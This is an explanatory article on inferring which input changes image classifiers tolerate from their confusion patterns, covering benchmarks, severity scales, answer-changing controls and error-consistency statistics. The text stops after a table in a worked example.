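# Mapping which input changes a model generalises over from its error patterns

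## What a model's errors can say about the changes it tolerates

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives one answer from a fixed list ("cat", "dog", "truck"). Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers collect inputs labelled with the right answers (the training data), and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on test data kept out of training. Both sets usually come from one collection, so the test photographs come from the same cameras, seasons and websites as the training photographs.

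The data a model receives in use rarely match that collection so well. A hospital buys a new scanner, a lens fogs up, or customers phrase their questions differently. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later is called distribution shift, and inputs from the changed data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Some shifts do no harm and others ruin accuracy, and nobody can tell which are which from the ordinary test score.

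A tester can find out which input changes a model tolerates by making those changes deliberately. An input change is a specific alteration, such as blur, rotation, rewording or a switch to another hospital's scanner, and its severity is how strongly the tester applies it. A model generalises over a change if its answer stays right after the change. Suppose a model labels 95% of sharp photographs correctly, 93% of the same photographs after light blur and 60% after heavy blur. It generalises over light blur but fails under heavy blur, so the claim that it generalises over blur means little unless the severity is given.

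Invariance is easy to confuse with generalising over a change. A model is invariant to a change if it gives the same answer before and after it, right or wrong. A program that answers "truck" to every input is invariant to every change, but useless. Even a good model should keep its answer only when the change doesn't affect the right answer.

A model can fail in two opposite ways when its input changes. It can be too sensitive, as when a phone's photo album labels the same dog "dog" in daylight and "cat" at dusk. It can also be over-invariant, giving the same answer even though the change has altered the right answer. For example, mirroring a road sign with a left-turn arrow turns it into a right-turn arrow, so a sign reader that reports "left turn" for both is wrong about the mirrored sign. Training can cause over-invariance, because developers often add mirrored copies of photographs with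 the label unchanged. This is harmless for photographs of dogs, but it gives mirrored arrows the wrong label. Detecting over-invariance requires separate tests, with changes that do alter the right answer.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two imaginary models, A and B, sort photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Both label 95% of sharp photographs correctly. A tester blurs 300 photographs, 100 of each class, and tabulates each model's answers in a confusion matrix. The cell in row i and column j gives the number of class i photographs that the model labelled j, so the correct answers lie on the diagonal.

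| Blurred input | A: "cat" | A: "dog" | A: "truck" | B: "cat" | B: "dog" | B: "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cats | 55 | 38 | 7 | 42 | 3 | 55 |
| 100 dogs | 37 | 55 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 58 |
| 100 trucks | 14 | 16 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

Models A and B each classify 180 of the 300 photographs correctly, so both score 60%, but their errors are very different. A swaps cats and dogs in 75 of its 120 errors. If the task is only to tell animals from vehicles, A is right on 255 photographs and B on 185. In 113 of its 120 errors, B answers "truck". "Truck" is a sink here, a wrong class that receives a large share of the errors from the other classes.

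Scoring each class separately would not fix the problem. B labels 98 of 100 blurred trucks correctly, but it also labels more than half of the blurred animals "truck". A good part of its truck score therefore comes from a bias towards "truck" and is not evidence that B can recognise trucks through blur.

The tie at 60% also depends on the mix of photographs. If 80% of the photographs are trucks and the rest divide evenly between cats and dogs, the same error rates give A 67% and B about 87%. With 10% trucks, A gets about 57% and B about 47%.

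A model's error pattern is which inputs it gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. An error map is a table that records this pattern, along with how often the model errs, for many changes at several severities. B's entry for this blur would be "60% right, 94% of errors go to truck".

The numbers in the preceding example are invented, but the contrast has been observed. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with image networks on 16 categories under twelve kinds of distortion. It looked for lopsided confusions, where one class is mistaken for another more often than the reverse. People showed some imbalance in 71% of class pairs, compared with 54% for the networks. Where confusions were lopsided, however, the difference between the two directions averaged 0.141 for the networks and 0.042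 for people. Three standard networks were significantly more lopsided overall than people, although their accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

### Reading structure out of confusions

The method began in speech research, where studies of noisy telephone and radio links had mostly reported only the percentage of words a listener heard correctly. Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, objected that this measure treats all mistakes as equivalent, though they "are often far from random". One of five women read out nonsense syllables, each made of one of 16 consonants and the vowel of "father", while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing when they had to. Added noise and filters that removed high or low frequencies gave 17 conditions, with 4,000 responses in each. The listeners tallied their answers in 16-by-16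 tables, which the paper calls "confusion matrices".

Adding noise or removing high frequencies made listeners' errors cluster. They mistook p, t and k for one another but rarely for b. Removing low frequencies scattered the errors almost at random.

To find out what had survived, Miller and Nicely described each consonant by five features of its production: voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate, as in b but not p), nasality, affrication (the hiss of air through a narrow gap), duration, and place (where in the mouth the passage narrows). They then merged rows and columns that shared a feature value. Merging all voiced and all voiceless consonants, for instance, turns the large matrix into a two-by-two table about voicing alone. From each small table they computed the information that got through, in bits:

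T = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the share of trials on which the speaker said i and the listener wrote j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of sound i and answer j. T is zero when the answers do not depend on the sounds. With the speech 12 decibels below the noise, listeners still received 52% of the available information about voicing but under 4% of the information about place. In the terms used for models, the listeners tolerated noise when recognising voicing but not place.

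Their tables also contain a real pair like A and B. Listeners identified 1,059 of 4,000 consonants correctly when they heard only the band from 200 to 300 cycles per second, and 1,087 when they heard only 3,000 to 5,000 cycles. Accuracy was practically the same, but the low band carried 1.155 bits per syllable and the high band 0.624. The listeners' answers had the right voicing 93% of the time in the low band and 63% in the high band, where guessing would give 51%.

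Miller and Nicely then used the errors to predict which differences between consonants would stop mattering when speech was filtered. By their figures, cutting everything above 1,000 cycles removes place and duration, which leaves five groups of consonants that a listener can tell apart. So they rewrote sentences with one consonant standing in for each group, such as t for p, t and k. Over a good line this sounded like a marked dialect or a speech defect, but through the filter it sounded the same as normal speech. The paper gives no count of listeners for this part, so it is more a demonstration than a test, but predicting from the errors and then checking the prediction is the right method.

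The results for the five features call for caution because the features came from phonetics, not from the errors, and Miller and Nicely considered place the least satisfactory of them. In *50 Years Late*, Lovitt and Allen also repeated part of the noise experiment with data from 2005 and found that the relative amounts of information for each feature differed significantly from the original ones.

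The psychologist Roger Shepard tried to avoid choosing features in advance. In *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), he proposed a model in which the probability of confusing two stimuli falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", a kind of map on which similar things lie close together. Confusions between responses independently follow the same rule. Under these assumptions, errors are evidence about distances.

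Thirty years later Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, no longer had to put the exponential curve in at the start. *Universal law of generalization (1)* (2024), a set of reading notes on that paper, gives the recipe. It first turns confusions into a similarity score for each pair:

g(i, j) = √ [ p(i→j) · p(j→i) / ( p(i→i) · p(j→j) ) ]

where p(i→j) is the share of inputs of class i that get the answer j. A scaling procedure then moves points about in a space until higher scores go with shorter distances, as nearly as it can manage. The procedure imposes that ordering and nothing more about the shape of the curve. The curves still came out close to exponential across the twelve sets of data in Shepard's figure, consonants among them. This is his universal law of generalisation: the chance that a response learned for one stimulus carries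 over to another decays roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

The law's universality is still open to argument. Nosofsky (1988) reported identification and categorisation data that fit a Gaussian curve better than an exponential one. The Gaussian stays flat near zero distance before it drops. But Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) found support for the law with natural images in *Universal Law Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, and the published version, Marjieh (2024), draws on 390,819 judgements. Later theorists also derived the law from efficient coding, the idea that perception keeps as little information as the task allows. These results don't guarantee that a particular network's confusions fall off in the same way.

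The similarity score has a more immediate drawback for reading a model's errors, as the toy case shows. For model A, it gives cat and dog 0.68 and cat and truck 0.16, which is sensible. For model B, it gives cat and truck 0.12, lower than for A, even though B labels 55 of 100 blurred cats as trucks. This happens because the formula multiplies that 55% by the 1% of trucks that B labels as cats, so the score doesn't show that truck is a sink.

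Any true distance has this limitation, since the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that similarity itself need not be symmetric. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Tversky replaced distance with a comparison of features. If A and B now stand for the features of two objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

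s(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A without B) − β·f(B without A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people attend more to the object they are judging than to the one they compare it with, α exceeds β, and the less prominent object comes out as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

Response bias, a habit of favouring certain answers, could also explain lopsided confusions, and Tversky acknowledged that it was the usual explanation. He and Yoav Cohen designed an experiment to rule it out. They showed 32 people two block letters in quick succession and asked only whether the two were identical, so there was no letter name to favour. One letter of each pair was the known standard. When the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials. When the other letter contained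 the standard, they did so on 12.4%. The asymmetry is real but modest, and Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings.

Model B's confusion matrix cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Blurred animals may share a feature with trucks that the network relies on, or the network may default to "truck" when an image contains too little evidence to identify a class. Testing the model on blank images or pure noise would help, because if "truck" is the default, the model should predict it for those inputs too.

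### Inputs and answers only

This family of methods has no established name. "Error-pattern probing" is a fair description, but in machine learning "probing" usually means training a small classifier on a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer) to see what information they contain. Unlike that kind of probing, analysing error patterns requires only inputs and answers, not access to the inside of the network, so a tester can apply the same procedure to a person, an open model and a commercial model available only through an interface.

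Any account of a model's internals based on its errors remains an inference, though there is some evidence that the inference can be sound. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used the confusions of 18 image networks to estimate how serious each kind of mix-up is for each network. The estimates correlated with the activations in all 18 networks. This supports using errors as a guide to a network's internals, but it doesn't show which feature any one network depends on.

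The tester works in a fairly fixed order. The tester first chooses the changes and their severities, then counts errors on both the changed and unchanged inputs, because B might often mislabel images as "truck" even without blur. The tester then proposes an explanation of what the model relies on and uses it to make falsifiable predictions about changes that nobody has tried. For example, if B falls back on "truck" whenever fine detail is lost, then fog and heavy image compression should also cause many images to be mislabelled "truck". Finally, the tester collects foggy and compressed photographs and counts the errors.

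## Choosing the input changes and their strengths

If an error map has no row for rotation, testers can't use it to learn how the model handles rotated images. Testers get their changes from formulas applied to existing images, from simulators and image generators, from annotated photographs, and from newly collected data.

### Where changes come from

The easiest input changes to produce are parametric corruptions, which are formulas with a strength setting. Examples include adding noise, blurring and lowering the contrast. The tester knows the right answer for every image, can compare each altered image with its original, and can raise the severity in steps as fine as needed. But a formula that works on a flat image can't show the same chair from below or move it into a kitchen, and a deployed model will receive many images with changes like these.

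*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that places digital objects in chosen surroundings and varies their pose, size, texture and lighting. They tested it on a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The network usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but failed at the same zoom when the orange was in front of one well-lit mountain scene. Testing zoom and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

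A simulator also lets the tester design a change to test a specific hypothesis. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the network recognised coffee mugs partly by the coffee in them, so they filled a simulated mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

However, each object needs a digital copy, and the copy may be poor. In an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised the lemon every time but the bowl only 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%. On real photographs, it recognised bowls 84% of the time and mugs 42%. A row of the map built on that digital bowl would mostly measure flaws in the copy rather than the effect of the input change. The coffee result deserves some caution for the same reason.

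Leclerc and colleagues checked their simulator against reality. For each object, they rebuilt ten simulated scenes in a real room, five that the network had got right and five it had got wrong, and photographed them. The network's results on the photographs matched its results in simulation in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The match was weaker for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill.

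Image generators don't need a digital copy. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used a generator to draw 100 well-known animals and then add one leg to each. People checked the results and kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible. This manual check is necessary because a generator may fail to make the requested change or may redraw other parts of the picture.

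A tester can also label how existing images differ instead of altering them. For *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical photographs of the same class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting, texture and occlusion (something blocking the view). The error ratio for a factor is the model's error rate on photographs with that factor, divided by its error rate on all the photographs. A Vision Transformer, a common type of network, classified 84% of the photographs correctly. Its error ratios for texture, occlusion and unusual subcategories such as rare breeds were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got about a third of those photographs wrong.

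Such photographs show real variation, but the tester can't compare the same image before and after a change. A photograph with an unusual texture may also have an unusual background, and the label "darker" doesn't record how much darker the image is. The typical photographs were the ones that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, so "different" partly means different from images that ResNet-50 classifies easily. Idrissi and colleagues also noticed that models did worst on the factors where ImageNet's own labels were least accurate, so some of the apparent weakness may come from labelling errors.

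Newly collected data, such as ImageNet-v2's fresh photographs of ImageNet's classes, come closest to what a deployed model receives. But all the differences between the new and original photographs occur together, and the experimenter does not control their severity. Idrissi and colleagues object that such benchmarks identify hard photographs without showing whether pose, colour or poor light made them hard.

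| Source of changes | What the tester controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric corruptions | Type, severity, and the original image for comparison | Changes of viewpoint, setting or object; often realism |
| Simulated or generated edits | Pose, background, texture, objects, and combinations of these | Objects without a good digital copy; side effects of the generator |
| Photographs annotated by factor | Which factor to group by | Severity, and a matched original |
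| Newly collected data | Where and how to collect | Which of many differences caused an error |

Parametric corruptions are probably a sensible starting point for the map, because only they give a full range of severities with almost no effort. The whole map can then be checked against new data.

### The 16-class benchmark

Much of the later work on image errors uses one set of parametric corruptions that comes with human answers, from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran twelve experiments, one for each kind of change, and collected 82,880 trials, each one person's answer to one image.

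ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too fine for comparing networks with people, because they include over a hundred breeds of dog and most people just say "dog". Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). People clicked on one of the 16 after each image. A network gives a probability for every ImageNet class, so they added up the probabilities within each category and took the category with the highest sum as the network's answer. Guessing at random among the 16 gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

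Each image stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, and a noise pattern then replaced it for another 200. This limits the brain's ability to go back over what it has seen, an ability the networks in the comparison lacked. Five or six people took part in each experiment, except the colour experiment, which had three.

| Change | Levels, including the unchanged image |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | 2 |
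| Opponent (false) colours | 2 |
| Equalised power spectrum (every image gets the same balance of coarse and fine detail) | 2 |
| Rotation | 4, in steps of 90 degrees |
| Phase noise (shifts the wave patterns that make up the image) | 7, in steps of 30 degrees |
| Uniform noise | 8 |
| Low-pass filter (blur) | 8 |
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail and removes the rest) | 8 |
| Reduced contrast | 8, from 100% to 1% |
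| Eidolon I, II and III (three ways of scrambling an image locally) | 8 each |

In that design, different people saw different images, so we can't tell from their answers whether a person and a network fail on the same photograph. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated all twelve experiments with several people seeing the same images, and added five data sets, including sketches and silhouettes. The enlarged benchmark has 85,120 trials from 90 people.

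### One scale for severity

A blur setting of 5 and a contrast of 5% can't be compared as strengths because they are on different scales. If a model copes with blur up to setting 7 and with noise up to 0.1, a reader can't tell from those numbers which of the two it tolerates better.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found fault with each of the usual ways around this problem. Averaging over all the levels of a change hides how much harder some levels are than others. Picking levels that look about equally bad is subjective. Measuring every change by how much it lowers one reference network's performance makes the measure depend on that network's quirks.

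Their own remedy is to measure a change by how much it hurts people. They convert each person's accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln [ a / (1 − a) ]

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a fall from 99% to 95% counts for about ten times as much as a fall from 60% to 56%. The OOD score of a condition (one change at one level) is then

Δ = (mean logit on changed images − mean logit on unchanged images) / standard deviation of logits on unchanged images

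Statisticians call this quantity Glass's delta. It uses only the spread of results on unchanged images. If it also used the spread on changed images, a change that affects some people much more than others would look milder because it increases that spread.

On unchanged images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. Suppose four people look at blurred photographs and get 66%, 70%, 72% and 74% right. Their logits are 0.66, 0.85, 0.94 and 1.05, with a mean of 0.88, so the score is (0.88 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −4.5. If a low-contrast condition also scored −4.5, the two would count as equally severe, whatever their settings. An accuracy of 50% would score about −7.6, and pure guessing about −17.

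Xu and colleagues scored 65 conditions from 14 of the 17 data sets in the enlarged benchmark, with four people in each condition. In seven conditions, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on unchanged images. In 54, people did significantly better than guessing. Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores, and four curves fitted best after a penalty for extra ones. They read the four groups as regimes of difficulty:

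- Reference: unchanged images and changes that people hardly notice.
- Near-OOD: a moderate loss of accuracy.
- Far-OOD: a heavy loss, at a rate that depends on the type of change.
- Extreme-OOD: people are guessing.

They advise leaving the extreme regime out of comparisons between people and models, because its images contain too little information for errors to mean much.

Some evidence suggests that the regimes capture more than accuracy. People's wrong answers were more similar within a regime than between regimes, with an effect size of 0.60. The effect size was only 0.16 when the conditions were grouped by type of change. Some of the similarity under mild changes may be due to chance, because people made few errors there.

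The boundaries between the groups are less sharp than the names imply. Far-OOD is a loose group, probably because few conditions fall in that range, and other settings could have moved the boundaries. Each condition also had only four people. In the Eidolon I series, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on unchanged images at the weakest setting, but not at the next two.

Human difficulty is a natural measure for asking whether networks fail like people, but it has drawbacks for mapping what a model tolerates. A change that people barely notice scores near zero even if it makes the model fail, and that may be the result the tester most needs to see. Leaving out the most extreme changes removes conditions in which a model might still do well, since networks trained on a particular distortion can outperform people on it. Two changes with the same score can also destroy quite different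 information.

Scoring a new change also takes work, because people have to be tested on it in a laboratory. The resulting score applies to a 200-millisecond glimpse. For a task that most people can't do, such as spotting a tumour in a scan, the tester would need specialists to provide the baseline. It seems best to record both the score and the original setting.

### Changes that should alter the answer

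Most of the changes so far leave the right answer unchanged, so the sign reader that misreads mirrored arrows could pass every test of blur, noise and contrast. To catch over-invariance, the map also needs controls, which are changes that alter the right answer.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how extreme over-invariance can be in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image network that can run backwards, from its internal values to the image that produces them. Only some of those values determine the network's answer. They combined these values from one photograph with the remaining values from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network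 that can't run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this weakness to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the label but not for using the rest. Their images are artificial, and making them requires access to the network's internals. They prove that the weakness exists but don't show how often ordinary inputs expose it.

Training a model to be stable can make it more likely to keep its answer when the correct class has changed. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported that networks trained to withstand any small change to the pixels were more prone to this over-invariance than networks without the training. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020)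 attacked networks that came with a mathematical proof of stability. They found changes that were small enough for the proof to cover but altered the class according to human labellers, so the networks kept their original answers and were wrong.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes similar controls for language research. It recommends that the people who build a data set also make small edits to some of its test items that change the right answer. For example, replacing "dogs" with "cats" makes a true caption about two dogs false. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on it only if it gets every one right.

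Experts wrote such sets for ten data sets, and for many of these, writing about 1,000 items took roughly a week of one person's work. Models scored up to 25% lower on the new sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues caution that a model that does well may still mishandle edits nobody wrote, although a failure does reveal a distinction that the model has missed.

Vo and colleagues used a newer control of this type, pictures edited to show extra legs, for models that answer questions about pictures. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about a set of unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, which also included altered logos, flags and game boards, their average accuracy was 17.05%. In 75.70% of cases they gave the answer expected for the unedited picture, such as two legs for a three-legged bird. This figure is more informative than the accuracy,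 because a model that just counted badly would give various wrong numbers.

Matched pairs of original and edited pictures show this more directly. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen-3B answered correctly on 138 of 197 original pictures and kept the same answer on 131 of those 138 after the edit. Newer and larger models may do better on both tests.

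A control also has to resemble the change the model has learned to ignore. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) demonstrates this on a task where the right answer can be proved. The network receives points joined by links of different weights and must mark the links that connect all the points with the smallest total weight. Attaching an extra cluster of points by one link never changes the right answer for the original links, but attaching a cluster by two links or lowering the weight of an original link can.

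Dong and Qin trained networks to ignore clusters attached by one link. The share of cases in which such a cluster wrongly changed an answer fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method, and accuracy hardly changed on graphs of the size used in training. But the networks' response to clusters attached by two links, chosen so that an original link's right label changed, dropped from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. The control that used cost changes did not detect this loss, because the networks still responded to about 99.5% of the cost changes that mattered. The networks seem to have learned, in part, to ignore attached clusters in general.

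The same lesson applies to images. If a digit classifier has learned to ignore rotation, the control should be a 6 rotated until it looks like a 9. Redrawing the 6 as an 8 also changes the correct answer, but a classifier that ignores rotation could still pass that test.

### What to write down

Readers of an error map need to know the range of each change, including what a severity of zero means. In the 16-class benchmark, images with uniform noise are also grey and have their contrast cut to 30%. Xu and colleagues found that even with the noise set to 0, people's accuracy on these images differed significantly from their accuracy on unchanged ones. A reader who didn't know about the reduced contrast would wrongly attribute this difference to the noise.

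The spacing between strengths matters as well. The blur series in the enlarged benchmark runs 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 40. People did better than guessing at 15 but not at 40, so recognition could fail anywhere in between. Extra levels are most useful where accuracy falls fastest, and a tester can find that region with a quick first pass.

Combinations of changes soon become too many to test. Twelve changes at eight levels each make 96 test conditions, but pairing the changes makes 4,224. The tester has to select some pairs, preferably ones that occur together in use, such as darkness and motion blur, and should list what was left out.

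The record should also state who or what checked that the right answer survived the change, or that it changed as intended. Dong and Qin used a proof and a separate algorithm, and Vo and colleagues used human reviewers. With parametric corruptions, often nobody checks, on the assumption that the label still applies after a change such as blurring. But in 11 of the 65 conditions that Xu and colleagues scored, people did not do significantly better than guessing. If people can't see a dog in an image labelled "dog", a model's wrong answer is little evidence of what the model tolerates.

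## Counting errors and comparing error patterns

After a model has answered every image at every severity, the tester tabulates the answers for comparison. The counting is simple, but small samples can hide real patterns or produce false ones.

### From answers to a table of errors

The tester fills in one confusion matrix for each combination of model, change and severity, plus one per model for the unchanged images. Each severity needs its own matrix because the kind of mistake can change as well as the number. For example, light blur might make a model confuse cats with dogs, while heavy blur might make it label every image "truck".

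The tester then divides each row by its total, which is called row normalisation. One cell, for example, now gives the share of cats that got the answer "dog", however many cats the test contained. The tester should keep the raw totals beside the shares, because 1 out of 2 and 50 out of 100 both become 50%.

To see where the errors go, the tester also removes the diagonal of the confusion matrix and divides each remaining count by the number of errors in its row. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) explains that two systems that both classify an image correctly must give the same answer, so the full matrices of any two accurate systems look alike, whatever their mistakes. The tester then records accuracy in a separate column of the error map.

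These steps give the following table for models A and B, which both classified 60% of the blurred photographs correctly:

| True class | A: errors | A: wrong answers | B: errors | B: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 45 | dog 84%, truck 16% | 58 | truck 95%, dog 5% |
| Dog | 45 | cat 82%, truck 18% | 60 | truck 97%, cat 3% |
| Truck | 30 | dog 53%, cat 47% | 2 | cat 50%, dog 50% |

B's even split for trucks comes from just two photographs. To avoid reading too much into such rows, the tester can smooth them by adding a small number α to every cell before dividing:

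π(i, j) = [ f(i, j) + α ] / Σₖ [ f(i, k) + α ]

Here f(i, j) is the number of class i inputs misclassified as j, and α is usually 0.5. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. It gives unobserved mistakes a small share instead of zero and pulls rows with few errors towards an even spread.

The pull can be strong. With 16 classes, an α of 0.5 adds eight imaginary errors to each row. If people see 40 images of a class and get 85% right, they make only six real errors, fewer than the imaginary ones. Two conditions with few errors may then look similar mainly because of the smoothing. The published formula also adds 0.5 to the cell for the right answer, which can't contain errors. Smoothing only over the wrong answers would be cleaner.

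### How many trials a confusion needs

Suppose a model mistakes 2% of blurred cats for bears. The chance that a test with 80 blurred cats never shows this mistake is 0.98^80, or about 20%. An empty cell in a confusion matrix row of 80 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, using the usual 95% limit.

This makes the number of confused pairs a poor summary of a model. A 16-class matrix has 240 cells for wrong answers. If each of those mistakes had a true rate of 2%, the model would be 70% accurate, and a test would be expected to show about 80 different confusions with 20 images per class, 192 with 80 images and all 240 with 400 images. The count would rise with the size of the test even though the model hadn't changed. Counts of confused pairs are therefore comparable only when the tests are equally large, and the same goes for the share of pairs with lopsided confusions.

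The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on the particular images in the test. From 1,000 tested images, the tester draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some come up more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates the result from this new sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. When comparing two systems, the tester has to keep both systems' answers to each image together in every sample.

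Bootstrapping doesn't work for empty cells. A confusion that never occurred in the test can't occur in any resample, so its interval would run from zero to zero. The 3.7% limit better reflects the uncertainty in these cells.

### Failing on the same inputs

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether two systems fail on the same inputs. Both systems classify the same images, and the tester marks each answer right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of images on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Two accurate systems will overlap on most images by chance, so the measure corrects for the overlap that two unrelated systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would have:

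expected overlap = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

A score of 1 means that the systems always succeed and fail together, and 0 means that they overlap no more than chance predicts.

If two systems each get 900 of 1,000 photographs right, their expected overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If their observed overlap is 0.86, their error consistency is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22. Both systems then fail on the same 30 photographs, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

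Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as the probability that one system copies another's success or failure on an image. This holds when the two systems are equally accurate and the first succeeds or fails independently whenever it doesn't copy. A score of 0.22 is what we would see if it copied on 22% of the images.

The 0.22 is also quite uncertain. A standard large-sample approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.31 for 1,000 photographs. With 160 photographs, the size of some conditions in the 16-class benchmark, the interval would be about 0 to 0.44. In simulations, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap earlier research had reported between people and networks. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per system.

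Error consistency still depends on accuracy, despite the correction. If one system is right on 95% of images and another on 60%, they must differ on at least 35%, so their overlap can't exceed 0.65. The expected overlap is 0.59, so error consistency can't be more than 0.15, even if the better system fails only on images that the weaker one also gets wrong. If one system makes no errors, the score is always zero.

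Klein and colleagues advise choosing conditions where accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%, which keeps accuracy away from both extremes and helps to keep participants motivated. They also recommend that people get half of the images right when people are the reference for several networks. The score is then easier to interpret because it equals the share of copied responses whatever the networks' accuracies. A tester can't meet both the 75% and 50% targets exactly.

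A simpler measure is the share of images on which a model gives the typical person's answer. Accuracy affects this measure even more directly, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows. A model's accuracy minus its agreement with the typical person equals the share of images where the model is right and the typical person is wrong, minus the share where both make the same mistake. A perfect model therefore disagrees with the typical person on every image that person gets wrong. The paper also limits its conclusions by test size. It compares models a few points apart on a set of 500 images but doesn't rank models by agreement on a set of 80 silhouettes.

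### What error consistency has found

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared ten people with image networks on 1,280 pictures that showed an object of one class with the texture of another. The average error consistency between people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and no higher (0.066) between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. But it was 0.711 between the two networks, despite their different designs.

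Differences in accuracy explain some gaps of this kind. On their silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so the error consistency between a typical person and a typical network could not have exceeded 0.56. The score of 0.07 was far below that limit, and the difference in accuracy doesn't explain why networks agreed so closely with one another.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the later, enlarged benchmark, which had ranked 52 networks by their error consistency with people. They bootstrapped the entire calculation, including the averaging over conditions and types of change. People were still more consistent with one another than any network was with people. But every network's bootstrap interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data don't show which of two neighbouring networks makes errors more like a person's.

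The overall order was fairly stable. The rankings from the resampled data had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original ranking, so two randomly chosen networks kept their order about 94% of the time. (The paper puts this at 88%, but tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.)

Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. A Vision Transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, clearly ranked first for error consistency, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are less certain because Brain-Score doesn't store the individual answers and the team had to simulate them.

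Two networks can still differ in how consistent they are with people when their intervals overlap. The networks classified the same images, so some of the uncertainty is common to both and cancels out in a direct comparison. To compare two networks, a tester should bootstrap the difference between their scores and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

### Giving the same wrong answers

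Error consistency treats all mistakes alike. If one system takes a bear for a cat and another takes it for a book, they count as failing together. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues proposed misclassification agreement to separate these cases. It uses only the images that both systems get wrong:

misclassification agreement = (s − e) / (1 − e), with e = Σ_c q₁(c)·q₂(c)

Here s is the share of these images on which the systems give the same wrong answer, and q₁(c) and q₂(c) are the shares on which the first and second systems answer c. The term e is the agreement expected if their answers were unrelated.

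In the example with 1,000 photographs, both systems failed on 30. Suppose they gave these answers:

| First system's answer | Second: "dog" | Second: "bear" | Second: "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| "bear" | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| "truck" | 1 | 2 | 6 |

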